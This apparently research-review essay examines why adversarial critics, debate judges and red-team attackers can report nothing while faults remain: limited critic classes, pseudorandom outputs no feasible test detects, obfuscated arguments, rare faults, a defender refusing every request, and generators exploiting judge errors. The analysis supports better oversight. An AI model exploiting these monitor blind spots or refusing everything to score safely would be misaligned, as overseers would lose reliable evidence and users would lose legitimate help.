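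According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI described in September 2026 how a developer could make a safety case for training a new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment. By its definition, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. These checks matter because a monitor might report nothing because the model is honest or because the model has stopped mentioning its plans in its reasoning.

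### What would settle the question

Developers could learn a lot about whether training has reached equilibrium by testing the generator against new critics. They would freeze the generator at several stages of training and, at each stage, train new critics with, say, one, ten and a hundred times the computing power of the original. For each critic they would report its accuracy on held-out outputs, or its rate of successful attacks, with the standard error. Near an equilibrium, the new critics should do little better than the original, even with more computing power. If they do better with each increase, the original critic was uninformative because of its own limits.

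The new critics should start from several different models, because copies of the original may share its blind spots or the reluctance to explore that Buhl and colleagues worry about. The test also needs a control, because a procedure that never finds a difference would pass every generator. A developer could run the test on a generator with a known flaw, such as one that produces rabbits five percentage points too often. The best critic would be right 52.5% of the time, which is five standard errors above one half with 10,000 examples.

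For prover-estimator debate, Guan and Hou suggest a sensible order. Researchers would first check that the labels for the simplest claims are reliable, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate on unseen claims, and only then let the prover adapt to it. If the estimates then drifted back towards 0.5, researchers could rule out that the estimator had never learned to judge claims. They would still have to retest it on the earlier claims to see whether it had since lost the ability.

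For GAN-style critics, much of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Chi and colleagues already had responses to 500 test prompts from both GPT-5-Chat and their own models. Running the final critic on those pairs of responses would have shown how often it could still distinguish the two, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

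## Which faults survive a critic that finds nothing

If the tests from the previous section come out well and the generator and critic really are at equilibrium, no critic allowed in the game can do better than the current one. The generator may still have a fault that only an excluded critic could detect, or one that the game's objective doesn't penalize.

### Distance as a limited critic measures it

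Arora and colleagues worked out what a GAN's critic can miss because of its size. A network's critic class is the set of all critics it can become as its parameters change. Each critic D gives every picture a number between 0 and 1. The neural net distance between two distributions is the largest difference, over all critics in the class, between D's average output on pictures from one distribution and its average output on pictures from the other.

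If the class contained every function, this distance would be the total variation distance. In the pet example that is 0.3, and a critic that scores dogs 1 and everything else 0 attains it. If the critics had access only to a picture's average brightness, the distance between the same two distributions might be 0.

A neural net distance of 0.01 means that any feature some critic in the class can recognise is at most one percentage point more or less common among the generated pictures than among the real ones. The frequency of features that no critic in the class can recognise may differ by any amount.

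Theorem 3.1 in the same paper shows that, for a critic with p parameters, about p/ε² samples of each kind, multiplied by a constant and a logarithm, are enough to measure this distance to within ε. The proof relies on the number of meaningfully different critics being limited.

For example, suppose a class has 1,000 yes/no critics, and m pictures are drawn at random from a collection of a billion. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given critic's average on the m pictures differs from its average on the whole collection by more than 0.05 is at most 2exp(−0.005m). The chance that at least one of the 1,000 critics is off by that much is at most 1,000 times this bound, which is below 1% when m = 2,442. Doubling the number of critics adds only 139 pictures. Each extra parameter multiplies the number of different critics, so the sample has to grow roughly in proportion to the number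 of parameters p.

The result that helps us measure the distance also shows how a generator can pass the test without learning the distribution. A generator that only reproduces those 2,442 pictures is almost certain to be within 0.05 of the whole collection according to all 1,000 critics. The best critic then sorts a mixed pile with at most 52.5% accuracy, even though the generator leaves out more than 99.999% of the collection. A critic that could apply any rule would be right nearly every time. Arora and colleagues point out that giving the limited critic more real pictures doesn't help, because the limit is on the number of rules it can apply.

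Their approximate equilibrium has this flaw too, since its mixture of one-picture generators can make only about p/ε² different pictures, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The summary of the lecture *Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution?* (2018), which covers this work, calls this a failure mode of the GAN framework.

The theorem alone needn't alarm an overseer. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million pictures, already a lot of variety. The bound also shows only that a generator limited to that many pictures would pass the critic, not that training produces one.

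### Counting distinct pictures

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for the problem in trained GANs with a test based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over one half, because 23 people form 253 pairs. In general, duplicates become likely once a sample is about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities. The test has four steps:

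1. Draw a sample of s pictures from the generator.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples. If duplicates turn up at least half the time, the generator probably makes no more than about s² distinct pictures.

These were the results for several GANs of the time:

| GAN and subject | Sample size at which duplicates were likely | Implied number of distinct pictures |
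|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a standard design, on faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| MIX+GAN with three components, on faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, which also trains a network to turn pictures back into codes, on faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, on cars | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, on birds | 500 | 250,000 |

The face collection had more than 200,000 photographs, so two of the generators had less variety than their training data. The closest training photographs looked different from the duplicates, so the generators weren't copying their training data. Each picture could therefore look new and realistic even though the generator's output had limited variety.

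To see whether the critic's size mattered, Arora and Zhang trained the same GAN with eight critics of increasing size. The number of distinct pictures the GAN produced grew almost in proportion to the critic's size and then levelled off. This agrees with the theory, though they call the experiment a crude first test.

The test can greatly underestimate how many different pictures a generator produces. If one picture came up 10% of the time and all others were unique, a sample of 20 would still contain a duplicate about 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would itself be a failure. The test also relies on people to judge what counts as a duplicate. Arora and Zhang compared their results with the everyday experience that strangers rarely look alike, but running the test on real photographs would have given a firmer baseline.

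Among generated pictures of bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted pictures with the same noise pattern. Anyone looking at the pictures could see this fault, but 43 of 900 samples (about 5%) still had it at the end of training.

One reply is to use a richer critic. ALI's extra network seemed to help, but Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that designs like ALI can't rule out a severe loss of variety either. A critic could also look at many outputs together, as the birthday test does, because a single picture can't show a lack of variety.

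Bai (2018) argues in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* that the critic only has to distinguish well between the distributions that this kind of generator can produce. A moderate number of samples is then enough to learn the real distribution. For example, if a generator can change only its proportions of dogs, cats and rabbits, a critic class that can recognise each animal will catch every error the generator could make. The memorising generator isn't a problem here because it isn't one of the possible generators. For a large language model, however, nobody can describe the possible generators well enough to design the matching critic.

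### Differences that no feasible critic can detect

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, use an idea from cryptography to give strong evidence that a generator can fool even a much larger critic without learning the target distribution.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no feasible test can distinguish from a truly random string. A generator that turns 100 random binary digits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. Almost every random string differs from the nearest one it can produce in more than 20 of the 200 places, so the generator's distribution is far from the truly random one. A critic with unlimited resources could list everything the generator can produce and reject the rest, but at a billion strings a second, the list would take about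 40 trillion years.

Chen and colleagues assume that *local* pseudorandom generators exist, in which each output digit depends on only a few digits of the seed. They then prove that for a wide range of real distributions there is a small, shallow generator network with two properties:

- Its outputs stay a fixed Wasserstein distance away from the real data.
- No critic of polynomial size can detect the difference. (Polynomial size means that the critic grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.)

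The theorem allows the critic to be far larger than the generator. The amount of data the critic has doesn't matter, because the theorem concerns the true distributions rather than samples from them. It holds even if another generator could copy the real data perfectly. An exponentially large critic would detect the difference, but nobody can build one.

Nobody has proved the assumption, but it is widely believed, and mathematicians have proved that several large families of algorithms can't break one leading candidate. Chen and colleagues also trained a critic against a generator built from such a candidate, and the critic couldn't distinguish its output from random numbers, though they acknowledge that a better critic might exist. The theorem applies to a generator they constructed, and doesn't show that ordinary training would ever find one like it.

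A fault that the critic can't detect can still do harm if the harm depends on something the critic doesn't see. For example, anyone who knows the seed of a pseudorandom string can recognise the string immediately, and a program may behave well on every input available to the critic but badly on one that arrives after deployment. Otherwise, people using the outputs could not feasibly notice that something was going wrong, because their way of noticing would be a feasible test, and by the theorem no such test works.

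Chen and colleagues also show that certificates are hard to prove. Building a generator that stretches its input only a little, and proving without assumptions that shallow critics slightly larger than its output can't detect it, would settle long-standing open problems in computer science. An overseer will therefore usually have to judge by experiment whether a critic has reached its limit.

### A flaw that both debaters know about

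Debate has a similar gap. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Barnes and Christiano had found fixes for evasive answers, ambiguous words and several other tricks, but not for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The honest debater runs a test which shows that the number has smaller factors, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that a step in the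 honest proof is wrong without saying which one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart because the honest ones were also long and depended on every step. In one honest argument, they wrote out more than 20 claims and reached only one simple enough to judge directly.

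Random checking doesn't help much when few steps are wrong. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge has to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. If 100 steps are wrong, about 29 checks are enough to have the same chance of finding at least one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or its conclusion would survive a few mistakes.

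The original theorem for debate avoided this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and so always find the flaw. With realistic debaters, Barnes and Christiano now think that a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the honest debater has enough computing power to verify. A critic's failure to point to a flaw is then weak evidence that there isn't one.

The argument may have to be long because people need smaller steps than AI systems do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a computation that is short for an AI can be far too long to write out in a form people can judge. If the length grew as the cube, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. Debate was supposed to use the short version as a guide to the long one, but obfuscated arguments prevent this.

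The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids the need to find the flaw, but only by excluding correct arguments that a few errors could overturn. Barnes and Christiano couldn't distinguish those arguments from dishonest ones.

### Faults too rare to affect the score

Other faults are easy to recognise but seldom appear. Suppose a generator gives a harmful answer once in 10,000, the real answers never contain one, and the two distributions otherwise match. The total variation distance between them is 0.0001, so the best possible critic is right 50.005% of the time.

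An overseer who looks only at accuracy will have trouble seeing this. She needs 400 million answers for the extra 0.00005 to equal two standard errors, and even then the measured accuracy would fall short of that threshold about half the time.

A critic that recognises the harmful answer on sight and reports it needs about 30,000 generated answers for a 95% chance of finding it at least once, since the chance that n answers contain no harmful one is 0.9999 to the power n. The first critic needs far more because an accuracy figure mixes its few detections with hundreds of millions of answers that carry no information.

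| Harmful answers | Best possible accuracy | Answers needed if the overseer sees only accuracy | Answers needed if the critic knows the fault on sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50.5% | 40,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.05% | 4 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.005% | 400 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 50.00005% | 4 trillion | 3 million |

False alarms raise the numbers in the last column. If the critic also flags one sound answer in 1,000, then among 30,000 answers it flags about 33, of which about three are harmful. Detecting the fault from the flag rate alone would take about 400,000 answers, but a person could read all 33 flagged answers and find the harmful ones.

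Training does little to teach a critic to recognise a rare fault. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses, a critic that recognises it perfectly raises its average score by only about 0.00007 under the original GAN loss. A service that gives ten million answers a day would do harm 1,000 times a day through the same fault.

The usual way to look for rare faults is directed search, in which an attacker chooses its prompts instead of waiting for a fault to turn up. Suppose a harmful answer appears half the time on one unusual kind of request, and one request in 5,000 is of that kind. The answer appears only once in 10,000 responses overall, but an attacker that tries that kind of request will probably see it within a few attempts. If the harmful answer instead appears once in 10,000 responses to every request, choosing the request doesn't help.

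Directed search finds faults that ordinary self-play misses. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained new opponents against simulated robots that had learned their games through self-play. The opponents won by confusing the robots rather than by playing well in general. In language-model training, the attacker can settle into a narrow range of strategies, so *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's automated attacker, trains it against varied defenders. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) keeps the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levels off, because further training could fit the defender to the attacker's narrow strategies.

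### A perfect score for refusing everything

A critic can also find nothing because the game doesn't count the fault. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove this for a game between an attacker and a defender that scores only safety. The defender gets −1 if a conversation with a malicious user turns out harmful and 0 otherwise. The attacker gets the reverse. Their Proposition 6.1 assumes that refusing every request never causes harm, and the rest follows quickly:

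1. A defender that refuses everything always scores 0, whatever the attacker does.
2. No defender can score above 0, so it has no reason to change.
3. The attacker can't lower the score either, so it has no reason to change.

The pair is therefore at a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender is useless. A defender that answers every harmless request well and never causes harm also scores 0. The attacker has nothing to report in either case, so the overseer can't tell from its silence which defender she has. In *The Attacker in the Mirror*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found this problem for self-play, and the result here extends it to longer conversations.

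Scoring helpful answers above refusals doesn't always rule out a defender that refuses everything. In the game behind Theorem 1 of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a refusal scores 0 and a helpful answer can score more. But if the attacker always sends a harmful request for which refusing is the best response, a defender that refuses everything is doing as well as it can. The attacker can't lower the defender's score by sending a different request, so this is also an equilibrium. *MAGIC* uses a stricter kind of equilibrium that requires a best response to every request, which excludes this case if the judge scores helpful answers above refusals.

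Most practical methods therefore add harmless requests to training. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, half of the defender's requests are harmless, and safety and helpfulness count equally. With equal weights, a change that cut harmful answers from 2% to 0 but made the defender refuse another 5% of harmless requests would lower its total reward, so some harmful answers can survive at the optimum.

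La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues propose requiring zero failures first, then maximising worst-case helpfulness. That rules out harmful answers, but if the defender can't distinguish some harmless requests from harmful ones, it has to refuse both. When an attacker finds nothing, an overseer should ask how the game scored refusals.

### Passing the wrong standard

Even a well-designed game measures the generator against a standard that can be wrong. A GAN-style critic compares the generator's output with human work, so if it finds no difference, the output resembles human work, including its mistakes.

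The critic can even favour mistakes. Suppose experts make a certain error in 1% of their answers and the generator makes it in only 0.2%. The best critic then scores an answer with the error at 0.01/0.012, or 0.83, and an answer without it at just under 0.5. These scores are correct, since an answer with the error is more likely to come from an expert, but an overseer who used them to choose between answers would pick the wrong ones. The generator can also raise its score by making the error more often, and at equilibrium it makes the error 1% of the time. Combining the critic with an automatic check, as Damani and colleagues did, can remove this incentive where such a check exists.

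If the judge is a model, the game guarantees only that the judge approves of the answers. Suppose a generator gives unsafe answers 10% of the time, divided equally among 20 kinds, and the judge recognises 19 of them. Training removes those 19 kinds, but 0.5% of answers are still unsafe, or more if the twentieth kind scores well for helpfulness. The judge's accuracy before training doesn't predict its accuracy on the trained generator's answers, and the same is true of a monitor used in the reward. Arcadia Alignment's proposer exploited its judge's mistakes in a similar way.

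A judge that wrongly calls some safe answers unsafe causes the opposite fault. The attacker learns to ask the questions where this happens, and the defender learns to refuse them. The attacker then finds no answers that the judge calls unsafe, but users can't get answers to reasonable questions.

Paulus and colleagues also describe a version of their game in which the judge compares two answers and picks the better one. In this version, as with two equal debaters, a win rate of one half doesn't measure quality. The comparisons can show that no available answer is better, but not that any of them is good enough.

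A judge can also answer the wrong question correctly. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, had a language model generate bugs as well as repair them, to give it more practice material. Automatic tests decided whether each repair worked. The conference version, *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, reports that these tests certify that a program is correct but not that the bug is realistic. The generated bugs could drift away from those that programmers meet in practice, and the model then got better at repairing its own bugs and worse at repairing real ones. Every verdict in such a game could be correct and still mislead the overseer about how well the model works.

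### Estimating what a critic misses

A developer can measure some of these gaps by planting faults. Suppose the developer hides 50 faults in a batch of outputs and the critic finds 45. If the outputs contained two more faults of the same kind, the critic would have a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, chance of missing both. If the critic reports only planted faults, that is good evidence that few others remain, but only among faults that are as easy to find as the planted ones.

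Researchers need to test debate by planting one false step at a known place in arguments of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. They would tell the critic that the conclusion is wrong and record how often it finds the false step. A critic that guessed at random would find it 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. If real critics did much better than guessing on long arguments, obfuscation would be less of a threat than Barnes and Christiano fear.

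Two critics that work separately can also give an estimate of how many faults both missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one critic finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second critic found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%, so its 30 faults are probably about 30% of the total. That puts the total at about 100, and since the critics found 58 between them, they missed about 42.

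The estimate assumes that the critics' mistakes are unrelated. If the critics share blind spots, their findings overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. With 24 faults in common, the same calculation would give 50 in total and four missed. *Agon* (2026) trains two policies to challenge each other's reasoning and relies on their having different blind spots. Both are small modifications of one base model, and *Agon* states that the difference in blind spots is an unmeasured hypothesis. Running both policies on the same planted faults would test it directly.

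The best evidence on whether the judge's standard is wrong comes from outside the game. People with more time and expertise than the judge could examine a random sample of the trained generator's outputs. If they read 3,000 and found no faults, the overseer could be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, because a higher rate would produce at least one fault in a sample that size more than 95% of the time. The sample would need to come from real use, since a generator that passes on its training tasks may fail on others, as the code-repair model did.
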